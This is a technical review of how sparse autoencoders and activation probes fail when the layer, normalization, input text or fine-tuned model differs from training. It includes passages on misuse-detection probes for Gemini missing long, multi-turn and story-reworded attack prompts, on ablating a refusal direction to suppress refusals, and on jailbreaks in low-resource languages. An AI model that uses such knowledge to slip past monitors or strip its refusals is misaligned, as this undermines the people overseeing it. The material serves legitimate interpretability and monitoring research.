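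Activations can turn by 25° between layers even if the old features keep their directions. This happens if a layer adds a vector that is perpendicular to everything already in the stream and 47% as long as the old stream. An SAE from the previous layer would still detect all the old features, and if it missed the addition completely, it would miss 18% of the new stream's squared length. At 34°, it would miss 31%. These figures are rough because real layers also erase or rewrite some of what is there, which would increase the old SAE's error, while some of its latents may happen to match the new material, which would reduce it.

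Neighboring layers are similar enough to share a dictionary if the SAE is trained on all of them. Ghilardi and colleagues sorted layers into groups and trained one TopK SAE per group, taking each training token's activation from a random layer in the group. They limited the largest angle within a group to 36° on average, which let six SAEs cover the first 15 layers of Pythia 1B. Compared with one SAE per layer, the unexplained variance rose by about 0.015, and the added loss rose by about 0.6 percentage points to around 6% of the model's normal loss. Automated interpretability scores hardly changed. Quality fell faster with larger angles.

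An SAE will probably reconstruct activations less well at a layer it was not trained on. Ghilardi and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which SAEs transferred to both earlier and later layers, but reconstruction got worse with distance, and the decline tracked the angle between the two layers' activations. Lawson and colleagues found that the average activation norm grows with depth, so an SAE with fixed thresholds will tend to have too many active latents at a later layer.

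Besides the reconstruction problem, the active latents change from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues trained each SAE on the residual stream from every layer of a model, expecting a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they measured the variance of the layers at which each latent was active, as a percentage of the variance over all latents. A latent active at only one layer would score 0%, and the average would be 100% if latents had no preference for any layer. Over many tokens, the average was between 54% and 88%, depending on the model. On a single token, however, a latent was active over a much narrower range of layers, with a variance only about 1% to 10% of its variance over many tokens.

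In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, scores of 70% over many tokens and 5% on a single token would give standard deviations of about 6 layers and just over 1 layer. So the same latent can be useful in many parts of the network, but on any given token it is typically active for only a layer or two. Someone who is off by one layer may therefore get a passable reconstruction and familiar-looking latents, some of which are wrong for the layer they meant to study. This error is harder to notice than an SAE that fails completely.

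If layers hold the same content in different coordinates, translating between them would fix the mismatch. Lawson and colleagues tried this with the tuned lens, a learned linear map (plus an offset) that converts each layer's activations into the terms of the last layer. Latents became somewhat more spread out over the layers on single tokens but less spread out over many tokens, with scores of about 37% to 41%, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Another map might do better, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, not to align layers.

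### Normalizing twice, or not at all

Written out, the encoder that Lieberum and colleagues trained, with its scaling constant C and its subtraction of the decoder bias, was

f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc(x/C − b_dec) + b_enc)

and the reconstruction was C·(W_dec f + b_dec). In the published SAEs, the biases and thresholds have absorbed both steps:

b_enc′ = C·b_enc − C·W_enc b_dec

b_dec′ = C·b_dec

θ′ = C·θ

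The two matrices are unchanged. The published SAE gives the same reconstruction as the original because multiplying both sides of a comparison by C doesn't change which side is larger. The same latents fire on the same tokens, but their strengths are C times as large, so a rule like "ignore latents with a strength below 1" affects the two versions differently.

Things go badly wrong if the user's preprocessing doesn't match the version. Suppose C = 100, and two latents both had a bias of −1 and a threshold of 1 in training, with b_dec = 0. On some token, the raw activation gives w·x = 400 for latent A and 150 for latent B:

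| SAE version and input | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Training version, x/100 | 4 − 1 = 3, on | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, off |
| Published version, raw x | 400 − 100 = 300, on | 150 − 100 = 50, off |
| Published version, x/100 | 4 − 100 = −96, off | 1.5 − 100 = −98.5, off |
| Training version, raw x | 400 − 1 = 399, on | 150 − 1 = 149, on |

In the third row, the user has normalized the input to an SAE that needed no normalization. The biases outweigh the input, so most latents are off on every token, and any latent whose bias exceeds its threshold is on for almost every token. The reconstruction is nearly the same vector for all tokens, so it explains essentially none of the variance.

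The last row shows the opposite mistake. A latent now fires once w·x reaches 2 instead of 200, so almost any latent with a positive w·x is active. That is around half the dictionary if positive and negative values are about equally common. A TopK SAE would keep its usual L0 in both cases, but if the user normalizes twice, the biases determine the ranking and the SAE selects nearly the same K latents on every token.

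Centering can go wrong in the same way. If the user subtracts b_dec from the input of an SAE that already accounts for the subtraction, each latent's input shifts by a constant. Lieberum and colleagues did not use this step for transcoders, because a transcoder's b_dec is part of its prediction of the MLP's output and there is no reason to subtract it from the input. Code written for their SAEs may therefore need changes to work with their transcoders.

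Users of an SAE also need to know which normalization it expects, because conventions differ. Lieberum and colleagues point out that researchers at Anthropic scale activations to a mean norm of √d, where d is the number of entries in the activation vector, rather than to a mean squared norm of 1. For Gemma 2 2B, the two scales differ by a factor of about 48.

A third kind of normalization rescales every vector separately. dams2005 published two SAEs for layer 15 of the OLMo model, one trained on raw activations and one with layer normalization, which centers each vector and divides it by its own standard deviation. Both have 163,840 latents and a K of 64, and their final training errors are almost the same (0.303 and 0.305). The shapes of their weights don't distinguish them either. SAELens uses the settings file to determine that it should normalize the second SAE's input and reverse this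 after decoding, so someone who copies only the weights into their own code loses that step. Lieberum and colleagues absorbed C into the biases, but that isn't possible here because the divisor is different for every token.

### Why loading a model differently changes its activations

TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights while loading it, in ways that leave the predictions unchanged but make the weights easier to analyze. Three of these rewrites matter here. The first removes the gain from a normalization step. If n is the activation after division by its size, g is the gain and W is the matrix that comes next, then

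W(g ⊙ n) = (W·diag(g)) n

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The library can therefore multiply the columns of W by g once and set the gain to 1. This is called folding. The result of the multiplication stays the same, and so does everything after it, including the residual stream. But the vector that enters W is now n, when it used to be g ⊙ n.

The second rewrite, centering, does change the residual stream. LayerNorm, the normalization in GPT-2 and Pythia, first subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't affect any later step. TransformerLens can therefore adjust the weights so that everything written to the stream averages zero. An activation of (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0), and LayerNorm gives the same result for both, but an SAE does not. For example, a latent that reads the first entry with a bias of −4 has strength 1 on the original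 vector and is off on the centered one. In general, centering subtracts the average entry of x times the sum of the latent's encoder weights from w·x, so latents whose weights sum to zero are unaffected.

Gemma 2 uses RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average, so centering would change the model's predictions, and Lieberum and colleagues turn it off in their loading code. They also turn off the third rewrite, which centers the scores for the next token. That rewrite is normally harmless because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but Gemma 2 squashes its scores before computing probabilities.

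Because of these rewrites, the SAELens usage guide recommends loading models with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, since most SAEs were trained on raw activations. An SAE trained on a centered stream still needs the centering. The SAELens training guide suggests turning centering off. An SAE trained that way on the residual stream should work on raw activations even if the gains were folded, because folding does not change the stream. For newer models such as Gemma 3, SAELens uses a different wrapper that runs the Hugging Face model without processing its weights, so this problem should become less common.

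### The Gemma Scope transcoders need the folding

The general advice to avoid processing a model's weights can cause errors with the Gemma Scope transcoders. Lieberum and colleagues folded the gain g of the normalization before each MLP into the MLP's weights, then trained the transcoders on the folded model. The transcoders were therefore trained on n, the normalized vector before the gain is applied, but in the ordinary model the MLP receives g ⊙ n.

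Take an activation x = (3, 4) and a gain g = (0.5, 2). The root mean square of x is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, which gives:

- folded model: n ≈ (0.85, 1.13)
- ordinary model: g ⊙ n ≈ (0.42, 2.26)

If one row of the MLP's first matrix is (2, 1), the ordinary model computes 2·0.42 + 2.26 ≈ 3.11. In the folded model, that row is (1, 2), and the result is 0.85 + 2·1.13 ≈ 3.11. The MLP produces the same output in both models.

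A transcoder latent with weights (1, −1) and a bias of 0.5 has a pre-activation of 0.85 − 1.13 + 0.5 ≈ 0.22 on the folded model's vector, so it is on. On the ordinary model's vector, its pre-activation is 0.42 − 2.26 + 0.5 ≈ −1.34, so it is off. The ordinary model's vector is 63% longer than the folded model's and points 26° away from it, so scaling it to the same length would not solve the problem.

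This error is easy to undo because the gain g is part of the model's weights. One can fold the gain, as Lieberum and colleagues do in their published loading code, or take the activation after the division and before the gain. Dividing g ⊙ n by g also works if no entry of g is zero.

The same code leaves the normalization *after* each attention and MLP step unchanged, because the model adds the result directly to the residual stream, with no matrix in between to absorb the gain. Moving the gain into the preceding matrix would change the size that the normalization divides by.

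### Lower numerical precision does little harm

People often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that takes half the memory of the usual 32-bit format. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs in 32-bit precision, then tested both the SAEs and the model in bfloat16. The added loss at a given L0 hardly changed.

This makes sense given the size of the errors. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by at most about 0.4%, and the errors in thousands of entries largely cancel in a dot product, so only latents very close to their thresholds should switch on or off. By contrast, normalizing twice in the example above changed the input by a factor of 100.

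Training an SAE in bfloat16 is riskier. The SAELens training guide reports that SAEs often train poorly in this format, and its maintainers aren't sure why. One plausible cause is that rounding erases small weight updates. Near 1, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1.

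## How much does a change of input text matter when the model stays the same?

A tool can fail on text unlike its training text, even with the same model weights and the right hook point and scaling. Unfamiliar text can produce kinds of activations the tool was never fitted to. This complicates tests on fine-tuned models, where the text usually changes along with the model.

### The GPT-2 SAEs that failed after 128 tokens

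*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Joseph Bloom, 2024) presents twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream before each layer, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The model's normal loss was about 3.3, and replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction raised it to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

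In the comments, the researcher Sam Marks reported testing the SAEs for layers 1 and 7 with his own code and measuring a much higher loss. He thought the bug was about equally likely to be his or Bloom's. He first suspected padding, the filler tokens that bring short passages up to a standard length. These tokens are trivial to predict, so including them in the average would make the loss look too low.

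Bloom recalculated the loss on more data, and it was low again. He also let the model write text with an SAE in place, and the text seemed about as good as usual. He put the chance of a simple bug at 80% and mainly suspected a wrong hook. His SAEs read the stream before each layer, so anyone who used the stream after layer 1 would be off by one layer. He listed padding second and a different dataset third.

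Marks had already checked that his activations matched those from TransformerLens. His L0 also agreed with Bloom's, which made a wrong hook unlikely. Switching to Bloom's dataset, OpenWebText, reduced the squared error, but the loss at layer 1 stayed very high.

Bloom then ran one of Marks's SAEs through Bloom's code, and it performed badly until he added the decoder bias to the input. But the same correction helped only some of Marks's other SAEs, and Marks's code turned out to subtract the bias just as Bloom's did, so the problem did not appear to be a difference in how the two codebases handled the bias.

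Logan Riggs, who had got results closer to Bloom's, found that the reconstructions became markedly worse after the first 128 tokens of a passage. Bloom's and Marks's results differed because Bloom had trained and tested his SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had tested them on passages of any length. Neither had a significant bug, and Marks reproduced Bloom's numbers when he cut his passages to 128 tokens.

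The likely explanation is how GPT-2 represents position. It adds a learned vector to each token's starting vector, with a different one for each of 1,024 positions, and this becomes part of the residual stream. Bloom's training data contained only the first 128 of these vectors, so activations at later positions are shifted by vectors that were absent from the SAE's training data. In a 1,024-token passage, this affects seven eighths of the positions.

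Marks's SAE for Pythia 70M did not have the problem, although he had also trained it on passages of at most 128 tokens. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rotate vectors inside the attention step according to position and add nothing to the residual stream. Marks's training passages also varied in length and were padded on the left, and he wasn't sure whether this or the rotary embeddings explained the difference. Another commenter guessed that the failure occurs only when the model uses learned position vectors and the SAE was trained on short passages.

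L0 was normal in this case even though the reconstruction was failing, so a user who checked only L0 would have missed the failure. Marks warned that anyone who used these SAEs on GPT-2 with ordinary inputs would soon have problems. He suggested reporting the added loss both for passages of the training length and for passages of any length.

### Longer passages in newer models

Longer inputs did much less harm in a newer model with rotary embeddings. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on passages of up to 1,024 tokens. They tested two of them, both for the residual stream after layer 15, on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. (L0 could change because these TopK SAEs had been converted to use fixed thresholds.) The error had stopped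 growing by the end of the documents.

Even the 12% may not all be due to length. The test documents came from a benchmark for long-context models and the training text came from a general web collection, so the kind of text changed too.

Some increase in error with token position is normal. Lieberum and colleagues measured error by position on text like their training text and found that it was close to zero for the first few tokens, then rose steeply. For SAEs on the residual stream, it kept rising and gradually leveled off. For SAEs on attention outputs, it was almost flat after 100 tokens, and for SAEs on MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. An SAE can therefore have lower error on 50-token chat prompts than on 1,000-token web pages because the prompts are shorter. Comparisons between kinds of text should use passages of equal length or compare the error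 position by position.

### Language, subject and chat

Lieberum and colleagues also tested their SAEs on different parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. The added loss was lowest on a set of mathematics exercises, possibly because these are so formulaic. It was highest on Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suggest the loss was highest there because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text.

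The most useful experiment on this question is in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024). Kissane and colleagues used the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, then tested each SAE on both kinds of text. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, the same hook point and settings, and 400 million training tokens. Kissane and colleagues wrapped the Pile documents in the model's chat format, so both SAEs had seen the format and differed in the content of their training text.

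| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chats | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Chats | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

On unfamiliar text, each SAE used more latents than the native one and still reconstructed the activations less accurately. Its added loss was 29% higher than the native SAE's on chats and more than twice as high on the Pile.

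It is easy to mistake the effect of new text for the effect of a new model. On the original model, the Pile SAE explains 80.8% of the variance on web text and 75.4% on chats. Suppose a researcher runs it on chats with a fine-tuned version of the model and gets 72%. Of the 8.8-point drop from the web text score, the change of text would account for 5.4 points and the fine-tuning for only 3.4. To separate the two effects, the researcher has to run both models on the same chats, with the same formatting and length.

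### Refusal in a web-text SAE

A difference of five or six points in explained variance may sound harmless, but it can hide the loss of the one thing a researcher wants to study. Kissane and colleagues looked at refusal. Earlier work had found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. It is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones:

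r = mean(x, harmful) − mean(x, harmless)

Putting the SAE's reconstructions in place of the activations gives its version of this direction. The decoder bias cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

r̂ = W_dec · [mean(f, harmful) − mean(f, harmless)]

r̂ is a sum of latent directions, each weighted by how much more active that latent is on harmful instructions. Kissane and colleagues took the latents with the largest weights and refitted those weights to match r as closely as possible. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to match r more closely than one latent from the chat SAE did.

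The chat SAE's latents were also easier to interpret. Its top latent was active on the formatting tokens just after a harmful request. The Pile SAE's top latent was also active on formatting tokens, but often at the end of the assistant's answer, and its second was active mostly on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues also tried removing the direction of a single latent from all of the model's activations. Removing the chat SAE's most refusal-like latent suppressed refusals slightly better than removing r. Removing the Pile SAE's best candidate worked less well, and that latent seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb".

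Kissane and colleagues think frequency explains this. Web pages often mention harmful things but rarely contain harmful instructions to an assistant, so an SAE with a limited dictionary gains little by dedicating a latent to such instructions. A larger dictionary might have room for one.

An SAE trained on the base Qwen model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. For this task, matching the text mattered more than matching the model version. The experiment used one very small model and a single ReLU SAE for each combination of model version and text, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

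### Classifiers built from SAE latents

Some researchers hoped that SAE latents would classify new kinds of text better than ordinary probes. A probe can rely on any quirk that separates the classes in its training examples. An SAE learns its latents before anyone chooses those examples, so a latent may represent something more general.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this on answerability (whether the model has the information needed to answer a question). They used instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and SAEs trained for that model. With 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions, they searched for single latents that predicted answerability and trained linear probes to do the same. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%.

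The probe and the latents were both erratic on other datasets. The probe and several latents did well on equations with missing variables. Some latents matched the probe on another set of passages with questions, but the top latents did badly on yes/no questions. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities, where the model has to recognize a name, while a few latents did fairly well. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy over the best single latent on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets.

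When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found an SAE latent with over 80% accuracy, but it was often not one they had found by searching SQuAD. The SAEs therefore contained suitable latents, and the problem was choosing one using only one kind of text. Rewording the prompt's instructions in five ways made little difference to the latents or the probes, so small changes in phrasing did not cause these failures.

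Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes on different samples of SQuAD. The probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on other datasets varied a lot. Here too, the plain angle between two probes was a poor predictor of how they would transfer.

Larger comparisons have not shown that latents generalize better. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) compared SAE-based probes with ordinary ones on scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels and text unlike the training data. They concluded in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that the SAE probes did not consistently do better under these conditions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

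*Low resourced languages get jailbroken more*, a small forum study, reports that a change of language can even reverse what a latent predicts. One latent for instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B was associated with refusal in English (p = 0.014) but with compliance in Japanese. However, this is weak evidence that the latent represented refusal at all, because about 200 latents in a dictionary of 16,000 unrelated ones would reach that p-value by chance.

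### Misuse probes on very long prompts

The clearest example of probes failing on new text comes from a system built for real use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts. They built the long attack prompts for testing by placing an attack request before, after or inside a collection of code repositories. The benign long prompts, built in much the same way, averaged over 900,000 tokens.

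The table compares the error rates of five probes with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was asked to classify the prompts. The benign conversations resembled attacks by design.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
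| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Attention, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The first probe misses almost every long attack because it averages scores over the whole prompt, which dilutes the harmful tokens. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, all others score −1, and the probe flags a prompt whose average is above 0. If 200 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens are harmful, the average is 0.2 and the probe flags it. With the same 200 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, the average is −0.9987. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because a harmless prompt of that length would average −1, and ordinary variation between prompts is probably far larger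 than the difference of 0.0013.

An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but the weights must add up to 1. Even if each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the 200 harmful tokens get only about 2% of the total weight in the long prompt.

Taking the maximum over tokens avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, and tokens are independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. One of the maximum-based probes built by Kramár and colleagues missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the benign long prompts. The probe with a ten-token window averages the scores within each window and then takes the highest average, so one stray token is less likely to trigger it and a short attack can still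 stand out.

A better way of combining the token scores solved the problem here. The windowed probe, which saw no long prompts in training, did about as well on them as probes trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

Multi-turn conversations were harder, even though the training data contained some. The windowed probe missed 26% of these attacks and 9% of the short ones. This may be partly because multi-turn attacks start innocently and escalate, which makes them difficult for any classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of them, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 21%.

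Deliberately reworded attacks were even harder to detect. The windowed probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, though it missed only 2.4% of those disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, none of which were in its training data.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Other probes are trained to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Published results conflict on how well these probes generalize. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* that this is largely because each paper tests a different kind of shift. They trained more than 2,000 probes, keeping the number of training examples at 1,800 while making the training data less and less like the test data.

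The score measures how useful a probe is for deciding which answers to discard. To compute it, one removes the answers with the lowest probe confidence and tracks the average quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the probe ranks the answers perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than random removal. The results below are for a small neural network that reads the middle layer, averaged over three test sets each for short and long answers.

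| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Gemma 2 9B, short | Llama, long | Gemma, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Many others, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No probe: model's own probability | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

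For short answers, the probe lost between a quarter and four fifths of its score on new data. The probability the model gave to its own answer, which needed no training, did better than the probe in every row except the first. For long answers, the probe lost almost all of its score. Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than similarity to the test data, since for short answers, training on several datasets from a different task worked better than training on a single dataset from the same task.

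Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately worked well, so the information was still in the activations, and the old probes were misaligned with the new text.

Some choices that made little difference on familiar text had a large effect on unfamiliar text. In a smaller set of tests, averaging the activations over the whole answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and using only the last token scored 0.57. After training on a different task, those scores fell to 0.25 and 0.09. Moving from the middle layer to the last lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.52 on familiar data, and from 0.25 to −0.05 after training on a different task.

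The size of the drop also depends partly on how the answers are graded. When another language model judged them, the Llama probe kept 71% of its score on short answers after training on several datasets from a different task. With the automatic measure used in the table, it kept 56%.

Frozen probes performed much better in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026). Each prompt listed eight pairs of a noun and an action word, added distracting text, and then asked for the action word paired with one of the nouns. A linear probe decoded the correct word from the model's activations. Disagreement between the probe and the model's answer served as a warning that the answer was wrong.

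Ravulapalli and colleagues compared this warning with the model's own confidence on six models. On familiar prompts, the warning's AUROC was higher than that of the model's confidence by an average of 0.12. They then kept the probes frozen and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction, one at a time. The advantage still averaged 0.10, and every model kept a positive advantage under each change. With two changes at once, the advantage averaged about 0.07 and became negative for one model, whose probe had only a slight advantage to begin with.

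AUROC could have fallen while the advantage held steady, if the model's confidence also became less informative on the new prompts. The shifts were also milder than those of Stacey and colleagues. The words and the filler changed, but every prompt asked the same kind of question in the same format. Moving from trivia to summaries changes what counts as a correct answer, so there is much less reason to expect a probe trained on one to work on the other.

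## Do sparse autoencoders trained on a base model work on its fine-tuned versions?

SAEs trained on a base model usually work on the middle layers of its fine-tuned versions, judged by how much their reconstructions harm the model's predictions. They do noticeably worse on explained variance, and on a few models they fail completely. This matters because many public SAEs are trained on base models, while the models people talk to are fine-tuned. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining text, and then applied it to chats with fine-tuned versions.

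### The experiment behind the common belief

The belief that SAEs carry over from base models to chat models goes back to an experiment from 2024, which Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues both cite as the precedent for their own tests. The researchers used three open models and their chat versions: Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the original Gemma 2B. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both on text from the Pile and at the same middle layer of the residual stream. They then ran each SAE on both models, again on the Pile and without chat formatting, so a change of text can't explain the differences. These are the results for Mistral:

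| SAE trained on | Model tested | L0 | Explained variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

On the chat model, the base SAE added 0.10 to the loss and the native SAE added 0.08, so the model gives the correct next token only about 2% less probability with the base SAE than with the native one. The loss-recovered scores, 98.85% and 99.01%, look almost identical, and the claim that SAEs transfer is based on these results.

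The rest of the table supports the opposite conclusion. The base SAE left 39% of the variance in the chat model's activations unexplained, compared with 31% for the native SAE, so its error was about a quarter larger. The base SAE also used more latents per token (126, compared with 101), so the gap would probably be wider if both used the same number.

Both conclusions are correct, because explained variance counts every error by its size, while added loss counts only errors that make the model's predictions worse. The base SAE's extra errors mostly did little harm to predictions on web text. They could still matter to someone studying what the chat model represents, especially if the SAE fails to reconstruct whatever the chat tuning added.

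For Qwen, the two measures conflicted even more. The base SAE explained 59% of the chat model's variance and the native SAE 76%, but the base SAE added less loss (0.24 compared with 0.43) and used fewer latents (18 compared with 27). This may be because chat tuning had made the model worse at predicting web text (its normal loss was 2.99, compared with 2.29 for the base model), and an SAE that leaves out what the tuning added might undo some of that harm. If so, a low added loss on web text could partly reflect the SAE's failure to capture the fine-tuning.

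The researchers also gave Mistral's chat version about 50 instructions and tested the SAEs on its answers. The base SAE explained 50% of the variance and the native SAE 54%. Both scores are far below the native SAE's 69% on the Pile, so changing the text lowered the explained variance more than changing the model did. The base SAE added 0.33 to the loss and the native SAE 0.30. The model predicts its own answers well, with a normal loss of only 0.16, so either SAE roughly tripled the loss.

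### A few tokens with enormous activations

The results for the Pile and for the instructions exclude less than 0.25% of tokens, those whose activations had norms above a cutoff set for each model. In all three pairs, these few activations had far larger norms than the rest, and the SAEs could not reconstruct them on the model they weren't trained on. In Mistral's chat version, 53% of these outliers were beginning-of-text markers and 46% were newlines. In Qwen's chat version, all of them were among the first ten tokens of a passage, and in Gemma they were all beginning-of-text markers.

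For Mistral and Qwen, the researchers also published results with the outliers included:

| Chat model | SAE | Outliers | L0 | Explained variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Native | Included | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | Excluded | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | Included | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Native | Included | 28 | 76.2% | 0.43 |
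| Qwen 0.5B | Base | Excluded | 18 | 59.2% | 0.24 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Base | Included | 46 | −160.2% | 0.70 |

For Qwen, excluding about one token in 600 changes the SAE from much worse than always predicting the mean to one that seems to beat the native SAE on added loss. If these 0.17% of tokens raise Qwen's average L0 from 18 to 46, each must activate around 16,600 latents, about half of the dictionary. The same calculation for Mistral gives around 20,000 latents, or 15% of the dictionary.

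A small relative change in a very long vector is enough to cause this. Say ordinary activations have length 1, outliers have length 50, and fine-tuning moves every activation by 4% of its length. An ordinary activation moves by 0.04 and an outlier by 2, twice the length of an ordinary activation. Many latents have thresholds suited to ordinary activations, so a shift of that size can switch them on. The outlier also adds 4 to the squared error, compared with 0.0016 for an ordinary token. If one token in 500 is an outlier, outliers contribute five times as much to the average squared error as all other tokens together.

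Native SAEs avoid the problem because their training data included these activations. When a researcher puts a base SAE's reconstructions into the chat model, the errors can also affect later tokens, because those tokens attend to the first one. Briefly training the base SAEs further on the chat model largely fixed the problem for both Mistral and Qwen.

Lieberum and colleagues found that the tokens Gemma 2's chat format puts before each user message have much larger norms than other tokens, and they excluded them when training SAEs for the instruction-tuned model. Every chat contains these tokens, so anyone who averages L0 or squared error over whole conversations has to decide whether to count them.

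### The Gemma model on which transfer failed

The base SAE for the original Gemma 2B failed on the chat version even without the outliers. It activated 219 latents per token, compared with 60 for the chat SAE, and its explained variance was −1,499%. It added 6.99 to the loss, while the chat SAE added 0.06. On the base model, the chat SAE activated 6,928 latents per token and raised the loss from 2.11 to 98.30. Replacing the activations with zeros raised the loss only to 12.45.

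The likely reason is that instruction tuning had changed Gemma's weights by an unusually large amount for a fine-tuned model. Mistral's and Qwen's weights had changed much less. A large weight change would be a convenient warning sign, because weights can be compared without running either model, but the evidence for it here is a single failure.

### Fine-tuning on mathematics and on code

A follow-up experiment tested more specialized fine-tuning, using a version of Mistral 7B tuned on mathematics (MetaMath) and a version of the original Gemma 2B tuned on Python code. It used existing public SAEs trained on the two base models, at layer 8 of Mistral and layer 6 of Gemma. The Python model was tuned from Gemma's instruction-tuned version, so it was two rounds of tuning away from the model its SAE was trained on. In both models, the tuning could change every layer. An SAE placed before the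 first changed layer would receive exactly the same activations as in the base model, so it would work just as well.

The researchers first compared the base and tuned models' activations on the same tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, or angles of about 15° and 48°. In Ghilardi and colleagues' measurements, the activations of neighboring layers in the Pythia models were 25° to 34° apart. Tuning therefore rotated Gemma's activations more than one would expect from moving to a neighboring layer.

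They then ran each SAE on 256,000 tokens of the text it was trained on, leaving out high-norm tokens when measuring loss and explained variance:

| Model | L0 | Normal loss | Added loss | Explained variance | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 83.4 | 1.78 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.76% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 90.2 | 1.94 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64% |
| Gemma 2B, base | 53.6 | 2.65 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 48.1% |
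| Gemma 2B, Python | 84.7 | 3.29 | 4.21 | −10.27 | 0.1% |

For Mistral, as in the chat experiment, the added loss hardly changed but the unexplained variance rose, here from 32% to 42%. For Gemma, an explained variance of −10.27 means the squared error was more than 11 times the variance of the activations. The added loss of 4.21 means the model gave the correct token about 1/67 of its normal probability.

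The Gemma SAE explained 97% of the variance on its own model, much more than the Mistral SAE, but this did not ensure that it would work on the tuned model. Its L0 of 84.7 on the tuned model wouldn't have raised much suspicion either, since many working SAEs have an L0 in that range. A clearer sign was the drop in dead latents (those that never fired in the test), from almost half of the dictionary on the base model to almost none on the tuned one. The newly active latents fired only weakly, with a maximum strength of 1.1 in a sample of 100.

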